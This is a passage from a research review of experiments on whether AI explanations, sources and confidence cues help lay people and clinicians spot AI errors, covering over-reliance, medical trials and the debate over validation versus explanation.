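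If the vendor replaces the model, the old record no longer shows how accurate the answers are. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took over from GPT-6 Sol after just seven days, as Artificial Analysis notes, which is too little time for most hospitals to check a useful number of answers. A hospital that wants to keep showing a percentage would need a contract that fixes the model version, or a set of questions with known answers to rerun after each update. Until then, showing no percentage would be more honest than keeping the old one.

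## Controlled experiments on whether explanations help people spot errors

Researchers test whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes by showing participants a set of AI answers, some right and some wrong. In some cases participants see only the answer, and in others they also see an explanation. Participants decide whether to accept each answer, and the researchers count how often they accept a wrong answer (over-reliance) or reject a right one (under-reliance).

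Here are made-up results for 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| Explanation A | 75 | 65 | 55% |
| Explanation B | 70 | 40 | 65% |

With explanation A, people accepted 15 more right answers but also 15 more wrong ones, so A made them more trusting without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanation B did make them better at this, but a developer who looked only at right answers would choose A.

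The overall score can mislead too. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and people behave as in the table. They judge 71% of answers correctly with A (0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 35) and 69% with B. A scores slightly higher, although people using it miss 65% of the AI's errors, compared with 40% for B. Someone who accepted every answer without checking would score 90% and miss every error.

### Results up to 2024

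Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that earlier experiments had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone did better than people with or without its help. Explanations can then improve results just by making people defer to the AI. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

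One possible reason explanations may not help people spot errors is that people don't think hard about them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that force people to think, such as making them answer before they see the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than simple explanations did. However, people tended to prefer the designs that helped them less, and most of the benefit went to people who enjoy demanding mental work.

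Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of doing so. In their experiments, a simulated AI helped people find the exit of a maze. The researchers varied the effort and the benefit, and found that explanations did reduce over-reliance in some situations.

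*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The review covers AI assistance in general, so its average doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

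### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that these results are mixed because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer.

Their main example is also a maze. If an AI only states that a maze has a way out, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Suppose a person can solve 70% of mazes alone and the AI can solve 60%. The person accepts the AI's routes that work and tries the other mazes unaided. If those mazes are no harder than average for the person, the two together solve

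0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88

or 88%, which is better than either alone, even though the AI is the weaker of the two. The check works in only one direction, because a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

Most explanations in published experiments don't allow this kind of check. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real and a plausible reason for the label, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Someone who reads only the highlights will accept the mistake. Highlighting works well for a question such as where Albert Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted article is enough to confirm the answer.

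Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In all five tests where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they did, but they performed just as well when they saw the AI's confidence without an explanation. This pattern closely fits the argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already known, so new experiments would be a stronger test.

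If they are right, explanations can do little for some high-stakes decisions. For example, nobody can verify a prediction that a loan applicant will default when the lender has to decide, because the outcome isn't known yet. A factor summary might still reveal an obvious error, such as counting a debt that belongs to someone else.

Showing similar past cases may help more than listing factors. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which non-experts used an AI's help to classify two sets of cases, one from a table and one from text. Examples of similar cases improved their overall performance, while highlighting the important factors did not. A lender could show a loan officer two past applicants who resemble the new one, along with whether they repaid. The officer could compare the prediction with those cases, though this wouldn't verify it.

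Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps people verify the AI's output. By that standard, the paragraph about the liver enzyme is useful because a doctor can check it in a textbook.

### Explanations compared with sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with sources, which readers can use to check an answer. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and a fictional AI called Theta was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

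| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Participants rated the quality of Theta's justification almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 on a seven-point scale) or wrong (5.51). Sources without explanations raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

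The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly. This is probably why participants who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The overall rates therefore don't apply to everyday questions, and the differences between formats are more informative.

Participants opened a source in 22–28% of cases, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them and 19.5% when there were no sources. People who choose to open sources may be more careful, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Even after opening a source, participants accepted the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time.

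Real products may do worse because the links in the experiment were all genuine and relevant and led to mostly accurate pages, unlike many links in the audits described earlier. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers exposed the error by contradicting themselves. For example, the one about Brazil began with "yes" but then put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones, so the contradictions helped, but participants usually missed or ignored them.

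Kim and colleagues had first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine of them thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this.

### Evidence one click away

If people skip sources because opening them takes effort, making them easier to open should help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence in the same window as the AI's answer. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to reveal two short evidence documents, and then either used the AI's verdict or asked for more research.

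This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more often than the AI's explanation (51.8%), its verdict (41.1%) or its certainty (31.0%).

A serious topic doesn't seem to be enough to make people check. Warren and colleagues note that participants clicked on links only about 7% of the time in the 2024 study of medical questions that tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Their own participants may have checked more because the documents were short and close at hand, and because the explanations referred to specific parts of them.

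A third of the participants got an explanation of the verdict, a third got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest got neither. The explanations didn't significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdict. Across all three groups, people used it 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Explanations seemed to reduce checking, since 83% of the group without one opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of the other two groups.

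Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how many errors the evidence prevented. The 35.7% looks far better than the rates for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the questions were different. Participants here could also ask for more research without deciding that the AI was wrong, which is easier than rejecting its answer.

Participants could also misjudge the evidence. The researchers had removed its publishers' names, and some people looked for other signs of quality, especially statistics. A document full of numbers could therefore have seemed reliable even if the numbers were poor.

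### Arguments for and against

An explanation normally supports the AI's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested what happens when people also see the case against it. They gave high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants couldn't solve the problems but knew enough to follow an explanation. The AI, DeepSeek R1, had answered half the problems wrongly. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether its answer was right.

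Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answer, another saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument by a different model, DeepSeek V3, that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw DeepSeek V3's arguments on both sides.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
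|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

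People caught errors best when they saw arguments both for and against an answer. The argument against may have helped by suggesting where a mistake could be. For one calculus problem, it showed how a sign error in one step would lead to a different answer choice. A medical system could do the same by listing facts that would make its warning unnecessary, such as the patient having already stopped taking warfarin.

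Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures give this only limited support. The group that saw only the answer had the highest rate of false trust, which the researchers attribute to participants' limited knowledge. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than that group and no more wrong ones, and they made just as many correct judgements as people who saw arguments for and against. The researchers also write that arguments for and against were the only format that led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, but in their table the summary did this too.

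Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers than they did without an explanation, about four more in every 100.

All these differences could be due to chance. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the gap between 53.8% and 60.4% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. The true margin is probably larger, because each person made eight of the judgements. The paper's results include no significance tests. Showing arguments for and against is promising but needs a larger trial.

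Participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the full traces. DeepSeek V3 had written those arguments to defend another model's answers, so the arguments could have described that model's reasoning only by coincidence. User ratings are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### Answering before seeing the AI

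Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice, so the researchers could tell when the AI changed their minds. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Three of the four groups also saw a factor summary, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

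As a test, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations to choose the option that the data and the AI both contradicted. Of the participants who took this test, 87% missed the instruction. The AI had just agreed with their first choice, so they had little reason to read further. In general, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

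The AI's suggestions still raised participants' accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly below the AI's own 73%. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

All three formats gave the same kind of information, but only the text and the bar chart made people significantly more likely to switch than no explanation did. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). These percentages are rough because they come from small subgroups in an exploratory analysis.

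Answering first can also make people stubborn. Participants kept a wrong first choice in about half the cases where the AI could have corrected them, and they were less likely to switch if they had spent longer on that choice. Spillner and colleagues suggest that answering first may replace some over-reliance on the AI with under-reliance. They can't test this, because everyone in their analysis answered first.

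Experienced people did much better in the trivia tournaments described in the discussion of confidence, where teams also answered first. Gor and colleagues report that the teams' first guesses were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.6%.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question seemed to help. Teams that had guessed wrong were 12% more likely to abandon their guess if they saw one. Gor and colleagues also compared the features that predicted a correct AI answer with those that predicted which explanation players chose. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs that an AI was right, but players were drawn more to quotations and familiar wording. Whether the explanation cited evidence from the question was the only feature among the six best predictors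 on both lists. However, the AI systems may have cited clues more often on questions that were easy for them, which could account for part of the benefit.

When one AI agreed with a team's wrong guess, the players failed to adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the time. If an AI suggests the same wrong diagnosis that a doctor already suspects, the doctor could have similar trouble giving it up.

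### When the AI is usually right

The AI was wrong half the time in the experiments by Kim, Warren and Palod and their colleagues. Researchers choose such high error rates so that there are enough mistakes to study, but people would soon stop using a real product that was wrong this often.

In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 participants judged whether tutors had praised students effectively, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI gave written reasons for its verdicts, participants accepted about 77% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 71% without reasons, and rejected about 14% of its right ones, compared with 17%. The reasons didn't significantly improve participants' overall accuracy, and each decision took over 70% longer. With or without reasons, participants scored below the 80% they would have got by always agreeing with the AI.

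About half of the participants were trained tutors. They were more sceptical than the others of right and wrong verdicts alike, so they accepted fewer wrong ones but also rejected more right ones. Overall, they scored slightly lower (71.2% compared with 74.7%).

The best explanation format can depend on how often the AI is wrong. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people judged answers equally well with full traces and with arguments for and against when half the answers were wrong. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge about 74% of answers correctly with full traces and 67% with arguments for and against. Out of 1,000 answers, arguments for and against would stop people from accepting three or four more wrong ones than full traces would, but would also lead them to reject about 70 more right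 ones. That might be worthwhile for drug doses, if a rejection only means a call to the pharmacist, but it would make little sense for music recommendations.

This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a better AI, but they would probably trust it more and might check it less. An experiment with realistic error rates would need far more participants, since each person would see very few mistakes.

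Fok and Weld object more generally to judging each decision by its outcome. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time using an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is clearly sensible, yet researchers would record over-reliance on the rare occasion when it was wrong. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment. By that standard, many people who accepted a wrong answer in these experiments may have acted reasonably, especially if they expected the AI to be as good as the products they knew.

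Most participants were also non-experts who had little to lose. Many decisions took only a few seconds, and a mistake cost at most 25 cents in Palod and colleagues' study. A doctor has more reason to be careful and can consult a colleague or the patient's records. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that participants couldn't check, so their results may not apply to people who can. When participants said they already knew the answer, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who also saw both arguments. Few participants said this, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

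Most of the experiments lasted under an hour, and participants often didn't find out which of their judgements were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The trivia players did get feedback, and they improved. When their two AI teammates disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end.

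## Studies of clinicians and other professionals using AI advice

Most participants in the experiments described so far had no training in the subject they were judging. Doctors have years of training, so they might catch mistakes that a student or an online volunteer would miss. Researchers usually test this by giving doctors vignettes (written descriptions of patients, often with scans or test results) along with AI advice that is either right or wrong.

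### A biased model with an obvious flaw

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US clinicians vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI predictions, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations, which highlighted the areas of the X-ray that the model had supposedly relied on.

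| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding explanations recovered about two of those points, but this improvement was not statistically significant. The true effect of the explanations could range from a slight further drop in accuracy to a recovery of more than half the loss.

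The researchers had expected the explanations to reveal the model's bias. For patients over 80, for example, the explanations highlighted low bone density, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered such explanations obvious and was surprised that clinicians kept relying on the model.

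Perhaps the clinicians didn't know whether a highlight in the wrong place meant that the prediction was worthless or only that the software had drawn the highlight badly. The participants were also fairly young (median age 34) and answered a web survey instead of treating real patients.

### Boxes and examples on X-rays

A 2024 experiment compared two ways of explaining advice on chest X-rays. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each looked at eight X-rays and then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI tool. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the area that supported the advice, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition next to the patient's own.

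When the AI's advice was right, physicians who saw boxes diagnosed correctly 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians also sided with the advice faster when they saw a box, whether it was right or wrong. They rated the two formats as about equally useful, so they may not have noticed the effect on their decisions. Every physician saw one of the two formats, so the experiment can't show whether either is better than no explanation.

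*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions without an explanation. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

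### Clinicians who ignored a better adviser

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues had 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). Without help, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average.

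Participants then saw recommendations that supposedly came from AI models. Two-thirds of the recommendations were correct. Some came with no explanation, and others with a placebo explanation, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. Other explanations either listed four features of the patient's history or gave prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

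| Explanation | Score with right recommendation | Score with wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations lowered clinicians' scores most when they came with a list of patient features, the format closest to a factor summary. This was the only format with which clinicians scored significantly below the 0.357 they achieved alone. The differences between the four formats were not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that listing features is worse than giving no explanation.

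The clinicians also made little use of good advice. Anyone who always followed the recommendations would have scored 0.667, but the clinicians scored 0.356, the same as they did without help. Correct recommendations raised their score by 0.027 and incorrect ones lowered it by 0.058. Because there were two correct recommendations for each incorrect one, the effects roughly cancelled out.

In an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. The familiar group rated the recommendations as more useful and was more confident, but did worse. Participants may have neglected the advice partly because the researchers presented each recommendation as the work of a different model, which gave them no chance to learn how reliable the advice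 was.

### Advice from language models

These experiments all used simulated advice or older kinds of model. Physicians don't necessarily benefit from having a language model, even though it can discuss a case in fluent prose. In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with access to a language model did not diagnose significantly better than physicians with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

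*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested whether wrong advice from ChatGPT worsens the diagnostic reasoning of physicians trained to use AI. The trial's 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They assessed six invented patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into some of the suggestions shown to one group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. The course was therefore not enough to protect physicians from plausible mistakes, though it may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

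In the follow-up trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training assessed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the patients contained serious errors. Half the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests and saw an accuracy rating for each piece of advice, with a red, yellow or green light, produced by three language models from different families. The physicians given this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

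This confidence indicator comes from outside the model being judged. It probably works best on errors like those in the trial, which researchers planted in otherwise sound text. If several models have learned the same falsehood from similar training data, they may all give a wrong answer a high confidence rating. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

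### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The best result for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 US radiologists were asked to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI help. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

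| What radiologists saw | Model's diagnosis right | Gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. It may have helped compared with the list of five, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone. They also followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning contained mistakes and 90.8% when it didn't, which suggests that many weren't checking it closely.

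Some of the benefit probably came from better advice. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed about one more patient in 20 when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a diagnosis alone, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning also received more accurate advice. Results still favoured the reasoning after the researchers adjusted for whether the model was correct. However, when they kept only the patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes the patients for whom the advice could have made the most difference.

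The percentages for wrong diagnoses are rough, because the model was wrong about only four to seven patients in each format. The result for the list is still striking, because listing alternatives is standard medical practice and arguments for and against an answer looked promising in the experiments with lay people. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities makes doctors feel that nothing is missing, so they stop looking for others.

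Other trials give less reason to expect the format of an explanation to help much. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased answers removed much of the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning didn't restore it. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners explanations as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The format affected how long they took and how much they trusted the system, but not their accuracy, which averaged at least 95% and so left little room for improvement.

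*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025. Thirteen of them measured whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

### AI advice in everyday work

Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics, and the rest were surveys or simulations. Jackson and colleagues note that when deployed tools have disagreed with clinicians' first judgement, clinicians have tended to reject the advice, and patients' outcomes haven't changed.

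*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a close study of radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. They used AI tools to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer or estimate the age of children's bones. In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' judgements and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly took the results into account, and they put effort into working out how a result could fit with what they saw themselves. Radiologists in the other two looked at the results but did not let them affect the final judgement.

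Clinicians may also lack the time to use an explanation. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) reports that some participants rushed through its questionnaire, even though they had no patients waiting, and argues that understanding a model takes more time than some health professionals can easily give. If an explanation takes 20 seconds to read and a radiologist reads 100 scans a day, reading the explanations adds over half an hour to the day.

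In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested three popular explanation methods with fraud analysts under conditions close to their normal work. They found no evidence that the explanations helped. An earlier experiment on the same task, under more simplified conditions, had reached a different conclusion.

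Rejecting advice can also be the right decision. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a US child-welfare hotline where a computer model scored each report of possible abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. Hotline staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had no detailed explanation of the scores, but they had the caller's account and the family's records.

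Clinicians sometimes take advice at work and benefit from it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Kenya. A language model reviewed clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers, some of whom worked for OpenAI, attribute part of the improvement to an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool, so installing it without that effort might have reduced errors less.

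### Why trials and workplaces give different results

Trials with deliberate errors mostly show clinicians accepting bad advice, while studies of everyday work often show them ignoring advice. Trial design partly explains the contrast. As in the lay experiments, the trials include a lot of wrong advice, and they often give participants a reason to believe it. In the X-ray experiment, participants read that the tool was about as accurate as experts. In the mammogram study, the first ten suggestions were all correct.

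Participants in a trial also have little to check the advice against. They can't examine the patient again, ask about an old injury or call a colleague. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The hotline staff could compare a score with other information, which may be why they did better than most trial participants.

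In practice, clinicians also learn from a tool's track record, and they are sometimes right to ignore it. *Behind the mask* describes a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested the model on patients at another site, only 843 of its 6,971 alerts (12%) were correct, and it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Explaining alerts this unreliable would not have made them worth reading.

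The two patterns can appear in the same experiment, as they did in the one on antidepressants, and both may arise because doctors don't check whether the advice is right. Doctors with a firm opinion reject advice that conflicts with it, while those without one accept advice that sounds reasonable. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025) describes doctors who felt comfortable with a psychiatric tool because, as one of them put it, they were "never surprised" by its recommendations, but a tool that never surprises doctors can seldom correct their mistakes.

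Clinicians also differ in how they respond to AI advice, and an average can hide those differences. McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, mention an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which some clinicians accepted every wrong recommendation and others rejected every one.

A hospital could settle much of this for its own tool by showing explanations with a randomly chosen half of the outputs, recording which outputs clinicians followed, and having specialists later review a sample of the decisions. Clinicians would then be responding to the errors the tool actually makes, at the rate it makes them.

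### The case for validation instead of explanation

Some researchers would stop asking for explanations of individual outputs and rely on validation, which tests how accurate a system is on real cases. McCradden and Stedman, building on a 2019 argument by Alex London, point out that doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work. Doctors need evidence that a drug works, is safe and was tested in patients like theirs. On this view, an AI tool should meet the same standard but doesn't need to meet a stricter one.

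McCradden and Stedman also draw on a 2021 paper by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They write that heatmaps, Shapley values and similar methods are not proven ways to explain a prediction about a single patient. Requiring an explanation could do more harm than good if it may be wrong about the patient and may also make wrong advice more persuasive.

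Afroogh and colleagues, who also put validation first, distinguish between trust and reliance. Trust is a feeling of confidence, which an explanation can create even when the confidence isn't justified. Reliance means depending on a system because its outputs have held up under testing, which doesn't require understanding the system. They would still keep explanation tools for tasks such as finding faults during development.

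Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial still followed a biased model after seeing explanations that highlighted the wrong part of the X-ray. A hospital could have found the bias without any explanations by comparing the model's accuracy for patients over and under 80.

A hospital can't rely on validation results from other places. The sepsis model, for example, performed well in its first evaluation and badly elsewhere. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) advises clinicians to ask whether researchers studied patients like theirs, what the tool was compared with and what happens when it is wrong.

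Some faults are easier to find by looking at a model's predictors than by testing its predictions. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. Tests on records from the same hospital might not expose the problem, because priests there did visit dying patients. The predictions could fail at a hospital where priests visit everyone or no one. A developer who saw the list of predictors could remove this one before any patient was harmed.

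### The doctor has one patient

The main objection to relying on validation is that it gives an average, and a doctor deciding about one patient can't tell from an average whether the tool is wrong about that patient. A confidence label that is the same for every answer has the same limitation.

Validating the tool on smaller groups helps only while each group has enough cases. If a hospital divided 10,000 checked cases among the 1,024 combinations of ten yes/no facts, each combination would average about ten cases, too few for a useful estimate. Real patients also differ in far more than ten ways.

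McCradden and Stedman describe two patients whom a tool rates as equally ready to leave hospital. One lives in the city centre and can easily come back. The other lives in a rural area, has poor insurance and is less likely to seek help, so a wrong prediction would be much more dangerous for them. McCradden and Stedman think the doctor can deal with this without an explanation of the prediction, by treating it as one piece of evidence alongside what they know about the patient.

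To combine a prediction correctly with their own knowledge of a patient, a doctor needs to know what the prediction already includes. Suppose a tool puts a patient's risk of bleeding at 10%, and the doctor knows that the patient has bled before, which doubles the odds. If the tool has already counted the earlier bleed, the risk is still 10%. If it hasn't, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, and the risk is about 18%. Validation can't show which figure applies to this patient.

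The comparison with drugs also partly supports this objection, because knowing a mechanism is most useful where evidence from averages is lacking. Doctors can prescribe warfarin without understanding it, but knowing that an enzyme clears it from the body helps them predict problems with other drugs that slow the same enzyme, including combinations that no trial has tested.

This makes a good case for giving doctors information about the individual patient, but not for the explanations they usually get. A heatmap wouldn't show whether the tool had taken the earlier bleed into account, and a language model's stated reasons wouldn't show it reliably. Removing the bleed from the record and running the tool again is a more direct test, as it was with the loan applicant's factors. Software could do this automatically for the few facts a doctor cares about most.

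Information about a single case can help even if it doesn't describe the model's reasoning. In the ChatGPT trial, traffic lights showed physicians which advice to doubt for each patient, and the physicians did better, although nothing on the screen explained how ChatGPT had reached its advice.

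## What laws and regulators accept as an adequate explanation

The law often requires a lender that refuses a loan to give the applicant reasons. None of the rules described below requires a complete account of how a model reached its output. Some require reasons that the affected person can understand. A US rule on medical software calls for a basis that a health professional can review, and several newer rules require only as much explanation as is feasible.

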